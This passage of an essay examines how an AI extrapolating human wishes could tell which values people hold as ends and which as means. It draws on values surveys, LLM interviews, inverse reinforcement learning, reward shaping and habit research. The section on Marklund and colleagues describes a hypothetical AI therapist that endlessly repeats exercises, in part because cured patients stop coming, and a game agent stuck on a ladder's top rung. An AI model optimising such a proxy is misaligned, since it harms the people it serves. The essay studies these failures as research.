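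Rokeach sorted the values before anyone ranked them, using "terminal" for desirable states of existence and "instrumental" for desirable ways of behaving. An extrapolation needs a different distinction. One person may want to be honest even when nothing comes of it, and another may want a comfortable life only to impress his brothers. Their rankings show how much they care about honesty and comfort, but not whether they want them for their own sake.

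In 1992, Shalom Schwartz tested whether people's answers reflect Rokeach's division. He had people in 20 countries rate 56 values, 30 worded as states and 26 as ways of behaving, from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). He then mapped the values, placing two close together if people who rated one highly also tended to rate the other highly. The values grouped by motive, rather than into separate regions for states and ways of behaving, as they might have if the two kinds were psychologically different. For example, true friendship, worded as a state, was near loyal and helpful, worded as ways of behaving. Schwartz dropped the division from his theory.

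This is good evidence against Rokeach's two lists, but weaker evidence against the distinction between ends and means. People who care about an end will usually care about the means to it, so the two should be close together on the map even if everyone distinguishes them perfectly. A correlation between wanting to be rich and wanting to be ambitious doesn't show whether either serves the other, or which one does.

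Schwartz's later questionnaire covers 19 values with 57 short descriptions of a person, and people say how similar each one is to them. Three of the descriptions are about wealth. One person thinks it is important to be wealthy, another wants the power that money can bring, and the third wants to own expensive things that show off his wealth. The last two value money for what it gets them, while the first may or may not. The questionnaire combines the three answers into a single score, so someone who values money for itself could get the same score as someone who values it for status.

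### Interviews by a language model

Language models make it cheap to interview many people at length. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, used one to look for values that people hold for their own sake. They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria for choosing that are "not merely instrumental". If you are choosing a restaurant to reconnect with a close friend in, you may look for one that is open and allows intimate conversation. Only the second criterion counts as a value, because it reflects something you want to honour or cherish.

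They tried their method on 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might put to a chatbot: what a Christian girl considering an abortion should do, how to deal with a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework, or what weapons the rioters of January 6th used. The interview then went through these steps:

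1. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asks what a good answer to the question should take into account.
2. If the participant replies with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asks what good thing the rule is there to enable. It may also ask for a time when the participant lived by the value, or for someone they admire who does.
3. From the replies, it collects the things that the participant pays attention to when making such choices. (Edelman had proposed in an earlier draft, *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (2021), that values are policies about what to attend to.)
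4. It checks whether paying attention to these things is part of living well for the participant, or merely a means to something else, and keeps only the former.
5. It writes the result on a "values card" with a title and a short list, which the participant can correct.

Fred could get "choose the job that pays more" onto a card only if he cherished high pay itself. The chatbot would ask him about a time he took a job for the money and what he was looking for. If he remembered looking for chances to say no to his boss, his card might be about independence. This method resembles laddering, but it starts from a choice he actually made, which makes it harder for him to answer with a general theory about why people want money.

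The participants then helped build a "moral graph", which connects values that people consider less wise to ones they consider wiser. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. When most said yes, the researchers linked the two values for that kind of situation. The graph had 85 values and 100 links. Klingefjord and colleagues offer it as a more open alternative to CEV, which in their view treats people as black boxes whose wishes an AI has to infer.

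The sessions took a median of 15 minutes, and 97 per cent of participants ended up with a card. About 89 per cent felt well represented by the process, and a similar share thought their value had been placed fairly in the graph. These figures are impressive for such divisive questions, but they measure approval, and the experiments on choice blindness show that people can approve of views they never expressed. Klingefjord and colleagues did not check whether the cards contain only ends, and they set aside a full defence of the distinction between ends and means.

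One conversation in their appendix suggests that the fourth step can fail. A participant who called abortion murder said she consults the Bible for guidance. The chatbot asked whether this made her more confident in her decisions, and she said it did. The chatbot never asked whether she would still consult the Bible if she could be just as confident without it. Her card, "Religious Adherence", lists the consequences of not adhering to religious beliefs as something to attend to, which seems like a reason to treat adherence as at least partly a means.

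The graph may be better than the interview at finding means. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another if a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second, for example because the first makes clear what was important about the second. In the homework case, participants judged that someone who moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity had become wiser. In the story behind this link, discipline was meant to foster achievement and personal growth, and curiosity can do so better. Discipline had passed the check for ends, but people were willing to give it up once they saw another way to get what it was for, so by the working definition it is largely a means. They did not rank igniting curiosity above or below a healthy family environment, because neither seemed a better way of getting what the other offered.

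The interview may also change the person's answers. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking through a dilemma with a language model temporarily shifts people's priorities toward their own interests. The researchers told the model not to argue for any value or recommend an action, and compared these conversations with reading a fixed list of considerations. People's broader priorities usually take years to change, so the shift probably reflects which values were on their minds. But if Fred talks to a chatbot about money, his wish for wealth may look stronger than it would have the day before.

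### Predicting a person from what they say

Another way to test self-reports is to see whether they help predict what the person will say or choose next. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, turned the answers of 93,000 people in the World Values Survey into plain statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". For each of 800 people, they showed a model up to 200 of that person's statements and asked it to predict the person's answers to 39 other questions.

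| Method | Broad answers | Finer answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, knowing nothing about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, with 200 of the person's statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| The most common answer among all respondents | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| A small model trained on other people's answers | 74.7% | 60.6% |

The broad answers only distinguish, for example, satisfied from dissatisfied, while the finer ones also show how strongly the person feels. GPT-4o did better with the person's statements than without them, but worse than a method that gives everyone the same answer. The trained model beat both, so the statements contain information about the individual. But to use that information, the model had to learn from thousands of other people which answers tend to go together. It could predict that Fred wants to be rich without learning whether he wants wealth as an end.

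GPT-4o is an old model, and a survey gives less information about a person than an interview does. Other researchers have tried richer sources or newer models, with mixed results. Su, Liu and Hu (2026) review several of these attempts in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*. In a 2024 study, models given two-hour interviews reproduced people's survey answers with a large fraction of the consistency that the people themselves showed when they answered again. In a 2025 study, models given full descriptions of people predicted them no better than models given only demographic facts.

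Su and colleagues tested whether interviewing people helps predict how they choose between competing values. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, asking ten open questions and a few follow-ups based on their answers. The participants then responded to 25 everyday dilemmas with no correct answer, and GPT-5 tried to predict their responses. It was right 40.0 per cent of the time with the full interview and 39.2 per cent without any information about the person. Always guessing the majority's answer was right 40.7 per cent of the time. With 46 people, the study could have missed a small benefit, but its margins of error rule out an improvement of more than about three percentage points.

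The researchers had another model examine 453 of the errors. In 85 per cent of them, it found nothing in the interview that favoured the person's choice over the alternatives. A separate check, made without seeing the answers, found relevant material for about half of all the choices examined. The option this material favoured matched the person's choice only 35 per cent of the time, while the majority's answer matched it in 48 per cent of the same cases. The interviews did make GPT-5 better at guessing the participants' personality types. People had described their fears, habits and principles, but had seldom said what they would do when two of their principles conflicted.

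*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) used casual conversation instead of an interview. Twenty people, mostly in their early twenties, chatted with a bot about their daily lives for about a month. A model then filled in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire on their behalf. Its answers agreed moderately with theirs, though it overestimated how much they valued independence of thought and action and underestimated how much they valued tradition. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of 20 preferred the one based on their own answers. Even so, 13 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values.

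None of these studies asked the models to separate ends from means, and some of the failures may have occurred because people answer the same dilemma differently a week later. But Su and colleagues' results are discouraging for an extrapolation that relies on general self-description. If an hour of self-description doesn't help a model predict a person's answer to an ordinary dilemma, it is unlikely to reveal what Fred would want if everything money buys were free.

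Su and colleagues recommend asking people about specific trade-offs they have faced, and about what they did rather than what they admire. They had already tried a mild version of this with 26 of the participants, who also answered four fixed questions on matters such as a compromise they had been forced to make or a rule they had broken. Predictions based on these answers were right 39.4 per cent of the time, compared with 40.2 per cent for the interviewer's own follow-ups. The researchers think such questions have to be much closer to the decision the model is used to predict.

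## Can a person's choices show which values are ends?

Ann and Ben would each pay up to 10 for a ticket to the same concert. Ann values the concert at 10 and the ticket itself at nothing. Ben values the concert at 5 and the ticket at 5, because he likes owning tickets. As long as the concert goes ahead, they make the same choices, such as buying at a price of 9 and refusing at 11. If the organisers cancel the concert, Ann will pay nothing for a ticket, but Ben will still pay up to 5.

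Someone who watched Ann and Ben only before the cancellation could not have told them apart, however many tickets they bought. A ticket seller doesn't need to, because he only wants to know what they will pay. But an AI acting on their extrapolated wishes would change their world, so it has to know what they would want after the change. If it let everyone into the concert without a ticket, Ann would lose nothing, but Ben would lose half of what he wanted.

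### Inferring rewards from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes how someone acts and looks for a reward function that would explain their behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought this problem into machine learning in 2000. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to a question Rudolf Kalman asked about control systems in 1964.

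The basic method assumes that the person always does what is best by her own rewards, and that the AI knows how her world works. Even then, many reward functions fit her behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the reasons for this. A function that gives everything the same reward fits any behaviour, because every choice is then equally good. Doubling every reward, or adding 7 to each, also doesn't change what she should do. Amin and Singh consider these ambiguities superficial.

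A more serious problem arises when two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the situations where we observe the person but different behaviour in others. Ann and Ben are one example, and Alice, who may choose vegetables for their taste or for her health, is another.

### Rewards that cancel out

People who train programs often want to reward progress towards a goal, because a program that gets no reward until it succeeds learns slowly. This can backfire. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a program for steering a bicycle closer to its goal. As Marklund and colleagues recount, the program learned to circle the goal, collecting reward indefinitely without arriving.

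Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell worked out in 1999 how to add rewards without changing what the program should do. The trainer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever an action a takes the program from state s to state s′, the trainer changes the reward R to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, the weight given to a reward that comes one step later. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that for any choice of potentials, the best ways of behaving under R are also the best under R′, in every environment. Their method is called potential-based reward shaping.

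The reason this works is easiest to see when γ is 1. The program then gains the potential of each state when it enters and loses it when it leaves, so the total over any route is the potential of the last state minus that of the first. If every route ends in a state with potential 0, shaping adds the same amount to all routes from the same starting state and can't change how they rank. A program that goes round in a circle gains nothing from shaping. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the condition is also necessary, so no other kind of bonus is safe in every environment.

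In the concert example, suppose holding a valid ticket has a potential of 5 and everything else has a potential of 0. Ann's original rewards are 0 for getting the ticket and 10 for the concert. Shaping adds 5 when she gets the ticket and subtracts 5 when she uses it, so her rewards become 5 and 5, the same as Ben's.

Ann and Ben behave differently after the cancellation because the shaped rewards also take away 5 when a ticket becomes invalid, and Ben's rewards don't. Suppose a third fan, Cleo, has the shaped rewards, so she gains 5 when she gets a ticket and loses 5 whenever it stops being valid, for whatever reason. The theorem implies that she would behave like Ann in every environment, so no choice could reveal that their rewards differ.

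This ambiguity doesn't affect whether the ticket is an end. Cleo would pay nothing for it if the concert were off, or if she could get in without it, so by the working definition it is a means for her, as it is for Ann. An AI that treated Cleo like Ann would predict her choices correctly, but it would miss the small thrill she feels when she buys a ticket and the small pang when she uses it.

### What a single environment leaves open

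If we observe a person in only one environment, shaping accounts for only some of the reward functions that fit. Cao and colleagues describe all of them for a person who doesn't always choose the best option but chooses better options more often. This gives an AI more to work with, because the frequencies show how strongly she prefers one option to another. Even so, the AI can assign any value v(s) it likes to each state and find exactly one reward function that fits both those values and her behaviour:

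f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

In this formula, π(a|s) is how often she chooses action a in state s, λ measures how random her choices are, and T(s′|s, a) is the chance that the action leads to state s′. The sum is over all possible next states.

A person's choices don't give an AI enough information to determine her rewards. Suppose she can be in ten situations and has three options in each. The AI then has 30 rewards to find. How often she picks each option gives it only two independent numbers per situation, because the three frequencies must add up to one. It therefore has 20 known numbers for 30 unknowns. The ten missing numbers are the values of the ten situations.

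Her choices therefore show the sum of what an action gives her now and what she expects to follow, but not how much comes from each. Cao and colleagues observe that many inverse reinforcement learning methods settle the split by tacitly assuming that people are short-sighted. Taken literally, that assumption would imply that Ann values tickets for their own sake, at 10.

### How much harm a small mistake can do

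Mistaking Ann for Ben may seem harmless, since it is wrong only about half of the value. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, which appeared at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, Marklund and colleagues show that a far smaller error can be disastrous. Suppose r is a person's true reward function, V is her value function, and r̂ is a proxy, meaning the reward function that the AI uses in place of r. The proxy conflates reward and value if

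c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV

for some β above 0 and no greater than 1. The positive number c and the number k only change the units and the zero point. The important number is β, the degree of conflation. At 0.1, the proxy is nine parts reward to one part value, and at 1 it is all value.

Their example has an ordinary state with reward 0, an unpleasant middle state with reward −1 and a rewarding final state with reward M. In each step, the agent can try to move on or stay. From the ordinary state, an attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability ε. From the middle state it always succeeds, and after the final state the agent returns to the ordinary one.

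Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. The agent then needs an average of 100 attempts to leave the ordinary state, so a full round averages 102 steps. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 per round, or about 0.19 per step, which is the highest possible average. The table shows the true rewards, the values (measured from the ordinary state), and a proxy that conflates them to a degree of 0.1.

| State | True reward | Value | Proxy |
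|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | −1 | 18.6 | 1.0 |
| Final | 20 | 19.8 | 20.0 |

The middle state is nearly as valuable as the final one, because an agent that reaches it has finished waiting. A proxy that is only one-tenth value therefore raises the middle state's reward from −1 to about 1. Under this proxy, a full round earns 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 a step, while staying in the middle state earns about 1 a step. An agent that follows the proxy will go to the middle state and stay there, where its true reward is −1 a step, the worst possible result. The same happens if the middle state's proxy reward is anything above about 0.2, which requires a degree of conflation of only about 0.06.

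Marklund and colleagues prove three theorems. The first is that if the degree of conflation stays above some fixed minimum, however small, the best policy for the proxy earns −1 a step in this example when M is large enough and ε is small enough. For a minimum of 0.1, their proof requires ε below about 0.033 and M above 900. The numbers above show that the policy can do badly at much less extreme values.

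The other two theorems show how an AI could acquire such a proxy. One common way to teach a program what people want is to have a person watch two short clips of behaviour and pick the better one. The program then looks for rewards whose totals over each clip would explain the choices. But people may also judge a clip by where it ends. Ann would prefer a clip in which she buys a ticket to one in which she doesn't, even if neither shows the concert.

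The second theorem covers clips that show a single step from a shared starting state. If the person judges the clips partly by the value of the state each one ends in, and the program has unlimited data that links all the states, the program learns the value function itself, up to a constant, which is conflation of degree 1. Both clips start in the same state, so that state's reward cancels out. The choice then depends on the difference in value between the two end states, which the program treats as a difference in reward.

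The third theorem applies this to the three states. With ε at 0.01, an agent trained this way gets stuck in the middle state whenever M is above about 1.01, so this happens even when the final reward barely exceeds the loss taken to reach it. Longer clips would teach the program a mixture of reward and value instead of value alone, but the first theorem shows that a mixture can be just as bad.

These results don't contradict Ng, Harada and Russell, because the proxy rewards the agent for being in the middle state and never subtracts that reward later. A shaped reward with the values as potentials would give the agent 18.6 for entering the middle state and nothing more for remaining there. The agent would still lose 1 for each step it stayed, so it would move on.

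Marklund and colleagues expect this problem to arise in practice where the most rewarding states are hard to return to, and the states that lead to them are unpleasant but easy to repeat. They give the example of an AI therapist that learns from transcripts of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask these patients to resist their compulsions for a minute, then for longer. An AI that learned to treat the short exercises as an end might repeat them forever, especially because a cured patient would stop coming.

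That example is hypothetical, and they expect a well-meaning company to notice and correct the fault. They also cite a real program that other researchers trained in 2018. It had to climb a ladder in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* to fetch a key. Its learned rewards were high near the top of the ladder, and it stayed on the top rung.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem applies only to the three-state example, and that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real cases, where learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value. Conflation is also not always harmful. If moving out of the ordinary state succeeded half the time, a full round would take only four steps. The proxy would then give a reward of 5.25 per step (21/4) for going round and still only 1 for staying in the middle, so the agent would behave correctly. For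 an extrapolation, the danger is greatest with ends that people reach rarely and after long effort, such as finishing a novel or recovering from an illness.

### People who choose badly

So far, we have assumed that people are fairly good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the rewards into behaviour and contains all her biases and errors. The AI observes only the behaviour and has to infer both. But any reward function fits any behaviour if we choose the planner to match. For example, Ann's behaviour is consistent with her hating music if her planner makes her choose what she hates.

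The obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and they find three absurd accounts that are about as simple as any can be:

- The person wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- She gets a reward of 1 for each thing she actually does, and her planner always picks the largest immediate reward.
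- She gets a reward of −1 for each thing she does, and her planner always picks the worst option.

Under the first account she has no ends, and under the second everything she does is an end. A preference for simplicity favours these two accounts, even though neither distinguishes ends from means.

A believable account of a person's choices takes longer to write down because it must describe each of the person's biases. For example, it would have to include that an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and that this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing all the rewards and the planner also gives a second account that fits the same choices and is almost the same length, so we can't even distinguish what a person wants from what she wants to avoid by choosing the simpler account.

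This argument has gaps. An explanation's simplicity depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the believable account is the shortest. The claim that believable accounts are more complex is also a conjecture, supported by examples but not proved. Neither gap affects the more basic result that behaviour alone is compatible with any reward function.

It also weakens the test that separated Ann from Ben. Ben may have paid 5 after the cancellation because he likes tickets, or he may care only about concerts and have bought the ticket out of habit. Watching him at more cancelled concerts would not settle this, because either account of his values, paired with a suitable planner, can fit whatever he does.

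Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which even the beliefs behind a choice are uncertain. A poker player has a full house, and only one unlikely hand could beat her. Her opponent is playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. Perhaps she wants to win money and is judging by the cards, which favour her. Or perhaps she is in love with him, wants to flatter him by losing, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the winning hand. Calling is rational in both cases, though the aims are opposites.

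We could settle the matter by watching her play when she knows his hand, or by seeing how she reaches her decision, if we knew which parts of her thinking represented the cards and which represented his behaviour. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people who draw conclusions from such observations already rely on many assumptions about what counts as sensible behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that an AI needs some too, because it can't learn them from observation alone. People often agree about when others are being irrational, which suggests that they share such assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that an AI would need only a few.

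CEV's clause "knew more" already assumes that a choice made with better information is a better guide to what the person wants. This assumption helps with Fred's two boxes but not with Ben, who knows that the organisers have cancelled the concert. The AI would need a further reason to treat his purchase as a bad habit, such as evidence that he would rather be rid of the habit.

### Changing the environment

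If we assume that a person acts reasonably well on her beliefs, changing her environment can reveal a great deal about which of her values are ends. Amin and Singh imagine an agent in a maze who always takes the shortest path to a square called x, passing through a square called y when it lies on a shortest path. The agent may pass through y only because it is on the way, or may also like y, though less than x. An experimenter can find out which by moving the walls. If the agent heads for y when x is 11 steps away and y only 4, y must be rewarding in itself.

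They prove that an experimenter who could rearrange the environment at will would need few experiments. He first finds the best state by letting the agent choose between pairs of states, and finds the worst in the same way. One experiment can include many pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. Then he offers a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. With 1,000 states, this takes about 27 experiments to place every reward within 1 per cent of the range between worst and best.

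Amin and Singh don't think anyone has this much control in practice, so they also ran simulations in which the experimenter could only build walls on a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried was wrong about some square by more than 5 on average. They therefore recommend using a series of mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

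Cao and colleagues show that, in their model, an AI can typically recover a person's rewards up to a constant by comparing the person's behaviour in two environments, if the same rewards govern behaviour in both and the environments differ in the right way. The AI can instead compare behaviour under two discount rates. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this to more environments and examines the case in which only the discount rate differs.

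Waiting can separate Ann from Ben without any cancellation. Suppose they both count a pleasure a year away at half its worth. For a concert next year, Ann will pay 5. Ben will pay 5 + 2.5 = 7.5, since he gets the ticket today. For a concert in two years, Ann will pay 2.5 and Ben 6.25. An AI that knows how they discount the future can then write two equations for Ben:

- ticket + ½ × concert = 7.5
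- ticket + ¼ × concert = 6.25

The only solution is that he values each at 5.

Not every change of environment helps. We learn nothing from moving the concert to another hall, because both fans still need a ticket to hear it. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the general case, in which shaping can turn the rewards in the two environments into the same function, so we can't recover their true form. Even a useful change may be too small. If the two concerts were a day apart, Ben's prices would be almost equal, and a slight error in measuring them would produce a large error in the answer. The method also assumes that his tastes don't change between the two observations.

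### Beliefs, cancellations and free entry

The AI also needs to know what people believe. If Ann hasn't heard about the cancellation, she will still pay 10, and an AI that assumes she knows will conclude that she values the ticket for its own sake. If an AI saw a man keep penicillin from his sick sister and didn't know that he thought the drug caused pneumonia, it would infer that he wanted her to die.

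The AI can undo conflation if it knows what the person expects to follow each state. In the three-state example, the value of the middle state equals its reward, minus the average reward per step, plus the value of the final state. If the AI has learned that the person values the middle state at 18.6 and the final state at 19.8, and it knows that she expects the middle state to lead to the final one, it can solve 18.6 = reward − 0.2 + 19.8 to get the correct reward, −1. The calculation has to use what she expects to follow, even if she is mistaken.

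The most direct test separates the means from the end to see what the person does. Psychologists do this by making a reward less attractive and checking whether an animal or person still works for it. In the concert example, we could remove the end by cancelling the concert, or make the means unnecessary by letting everyone in without a ticket. In either case, Ann would pay nothing for a ticket and Ben would pay 5.

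These two tests can disagree. Suppose Dan wants a ticket as a souvenir of a concert he has attended. If the concert is cancelled, he won't pay for a ticket, so he looks like Ann. If entry is free, he will still pay, because he wants something to remember the evening by. His ticket is a conditional end, like the mink coat. By the working definition, free entry is the better test of whether something is an end. Similarly, Alice's assistant could offer her an ice cream that is as healthy as vegetables. If she believes the assistant and still chooses vegetables, she probably likes them.

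### What a simulation could find out

Yudkowsky's plan gives the AI a detailed model of each person, so it could run many of these tests without disturbing anyone. Amin and Singh consider this freedom unrealistic for an experimenter, but it is much more realistic when the subject is a simulation. The AI could cancel the concert, open the doors or delay it by ten years, and return the simulated Ann to the same starting point each time. It could also tell her exactly what had changed and check that she believed it. A real person can't be reset, so she would remember the last test and might suspect the next one.

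But this depends on where the model came from. If the AI built it by copying how Ann's mind works, a simulated cancellation could reveal something that her past choices did not. If the AI only fitted the model to purchases she made before any concert was cancelled, a model of Ben would fit them equally well. The model's response to a cancellation would then reflect whatever the AI had assumed about her, and repeating the test would add no information.

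In that case, the AI needs evidence from the real Ann. This could be a choice she made when she could have only the ticket or only the concert, or an observation of how she decides. The AI also needs to know what she believed at the time. Ordinary life provides some of these cases, since organisers cancel concerts and people who inherit a fortune sometimes keep working. If Fred inherited enough to live on and still chased higher pay, that would be some evidence that he wanted more than independence. Other cases are rare or cruel to arrange. It would be cruel, for example, to harm a son while sending his mother cheerful letters, just to test whether she wants his welfare or only her own peace of mind.

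For values like hers, the AI would have to simulate her mind closely enough to reproduce her responses. The AI would still need an assumption about which of her choices are mistakes, because a perfect copy of her would make the same mistakes.

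## Does the brain store ends and means separately?

An AI with a detailed copy of Ann could also examine how the copy reaches a decision. In the 2004 proposal, Yudkowsky lists "a complete readout of your brain-state" among the things an AI might know about a person, and he imagines using one on Fred, who has decided to kill a man called Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him, which would make Steve's death a means of protecting others. But examining Fred's mind and its history shows that he hates Steve and that the rest is rationalization.

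This works only if brains keep some trace of which wants depend on which. The decision-maker in the penicillin example does, and an engineer could print out its utilities, but nobody designed the brain to be read that way.

### How value spreads to what comes before

People and animals come to care about things that regularly precede something good. Reinforcement learning has a standard model of this, called temporal-difference learning. The learner stores one number for each state, its estimated value. On moving from a state s to the next state s′, it compares the stored value of s with the reward r it has just received plus the stored value of s′. It then closes part of the gap:

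V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how much of the gap it closes, and γ is again the discount factor.

Suppose a girl hears the tune of an ice-cream van, joins the queue and gets an ice cream, which gives her a reward of 10. The tune and the queue give her no reward of their own. Both start with a stored value of 0, α is ½ and γ is 1.

| After visit | Stored value of the tune | Stored value of the queue |
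|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.75 |

On the first visit, the tune leads to a queue with a stored value of 0, so the tune's value stays at 0. The queue leads to a reward of 10, so the queue's value moves halfway there, to 5. On the second visit, the tune leads to a queue with a value of 5, so the tune's value rises to 2.5. If the visits continue, both values approach 10. Someone who read only these numbers could not tell that the girl wants to stand in the queue for the sake of ice cream.

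Stored values also lag behind the facts. Suppose the van has sold out by the fourth visit. The tune's value still rises, from 5 to about 6.9, because the tune leads to a queue with a stored value of 8.75. The queue's value falls to about 4.4 when the girl reaches the front, and the tune's value starts to fall only on the fifth visit. Hearing from her father at home that the van was empty would not have changed either value.

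Something similar happens in real brains. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys receiving drops of juice. At first, the neurons fired when the juice arrived. After the monkeys learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead. If no juice followed, their firing dropped when the juice was due. This pattern matches the term in square brackets, the gap between what the learner expected and what it found.

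Fear can spread in the same way. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives the example of a person who is afraid of snakes and turns down trips to the zoo. They may become anxious about any occasion where someone might invite them to a zoo, and then about whatever leads to such occasions.

A complete readout would include the rewards as well as the stored values, so an AI could trace the girl's interest in queues back to the taste of sugar. But this would only explain how she came to want to queue. To find out whether queuing is still just a means for her, the AI would need to know what happens to that interest when she no longer wants ice cream.

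### Making the food unwanted

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a test of this kind in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then made each rat ill after it ate one of the two foods, until it refused that food. When they put the rats back with the lever, they delivered no food, so that the rats could not learn anything new. Rats that refused the food they had worked for pressed less than rats that refused the free food.

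None of the rats had ever pressed the lever and got a food they disliked. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains that the rats must have known that pressing produced that food, and must have judged the food by what they wanted at the time. Pressing was therefore a means for these rats, because a stored value for the lever would not have been enough to explain their behavior.

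In 1982, Adams found that rats with enough practice can keep pressing a lever for food they no longer like. He let some rats press for food 100 times and others 500 times, then turned them against the food. The rats with 100 presses cut back, but those with 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked the food. Psychologists call such behaviour a habit, meaning that the sight of the lever triggers the press without any thought of the food.

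The second group's behavior does not show that it now pressed the lever as an end. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) describe a professor who tries to enter his building through a door he has used for years, although he knows that it is closed for renovation. As soon as he notices, he walks to another door, so he evidently does not value the first one for its own sake. Habits therefore make the working definition harder to apply, because an AI has to work out what a person would still want, not only what they would still do.

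Rats seem to use different circuits for the two kinds of behaviour, so a readout could help here. The striatum, a structure deep in the brain, helps to select actions. According to the review *Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions* (2019), rats with damage to the outer part of its upper region keep adjusting to the outcome's value even after long training, while rats with damage to the inner part form habits early. *Opening new vistas on obsessive-compulsive disorder with the observing response task* cites similar experiments on the cortex, in which damage to one frontal area made rats ignore changes in a goal's value however little training they had, and damage to a neighbouring area made them more sensitive to such changes.

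Vandaele, Mahajan and colleagues (2019) report in *Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training* that the difference between these two parts of the striatum fades as rats keep practising. Long practice doesn't always produce a habit. In *Decreased Firing of Striatal Neurons Related to Licking during Acquisition and Overtraining*, Tang, Root and colleagues (2009) trained rats to lick for two hours a day over 14 sessions, and the rats still licked less once they were full.

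Even if the division between these circuits were complete, it would separate actions that depend on their outcomes from actions that no longer do. Actions of the first kind are means to something, but identifying them doesn't tell us whether the person wants the outcome for itself or for the sake of something else, so the division would not separate ends from means.

### Do people form habits like the rats'?

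Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, adapted the rats' test for 32 people. After fasting for at least six hours, participants pressed buttons in a brain scanner to earn M&Ms and corn chips. One group trained for 16 minutes on a single day and the other for six times as long over three days. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant, and went back to the buttons for three minutes without any food rewards. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had tired of, while the three-day group pressed about as much for it as for the other. As training went on, a region at the back of the striatum responded more strongly to the pictures that signalled when to start pressing.

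De Wit and colleagues then tried and failed to produce habits through practice in five experiments. In the first, 74 students pressed foot pedals to prevent unpleasant shocks to their wrists. Some practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students, and showed the signals again. Responses to the harmless signal fell by 74 percentage points on average, and responses to the signal that still warned of a shock fell by 2, with no clear difference between the groups. In the second experiment, 72 people pressed pedals to avoid a loud noise, and a group with 96 practice trials per signal adjusted about as well as a group with four. The third used coins that lost their value in a pretend stock market crash. The last two repeated the task that Tricomi and colleagues had used.

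Four laboratories later ran a joint preregistered experiment and also found no overall effect of the amount of training. *What is habit and how can it be used* (Gardner, 2024) reports that habits that outlast their goals are common in laboratory animals but do not reliably appear in people's daily lives. Some of the earlier evidence for human habits is also in doubt. *Kicking the habit* (2018) found that people whose behaviour had looked habitual knew enough about its outcomes that this knowledge could have guided them.

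This is mildly encouraging for extrapolation, because the clause "knew more" assumes that people give up a means when they learn it no longer works, and most of de Wit's students did so within minutes. But they had been pressing pedals for less than an hour, whereas the professor had used his door for years. De Wit and colleagues accept that even longer training might have made people less flexible.

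### Means that outlive their use

Gordon Allport thought that some means become ends. In a 1937 article on the "functional autonomy" of motives, he described a man who first went to sea to earn a living and who still longs for the sea now that he is a wealthy banker. Allport saw the same change in a craftsman who still works carefully even though neither his income nor anyone's praise depends on it any more, and in the miser, whom Mill had discussed in *Utilitarianism*.

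The banker differs from the professor at the closed door. Reminding him that he has plenty of money won't cure his longing, because he already knows that. But the sea may now serve a new purpose, such as getting him away from his desk or reminding him of his youth. To show that he wants the sea for itself, we would have to offer him these things on land and see whether he still longed to sail. Allport's article relies mostly on examples of this sort, which show that a motive can outlast its first purpose but don't rule out that it serves another.

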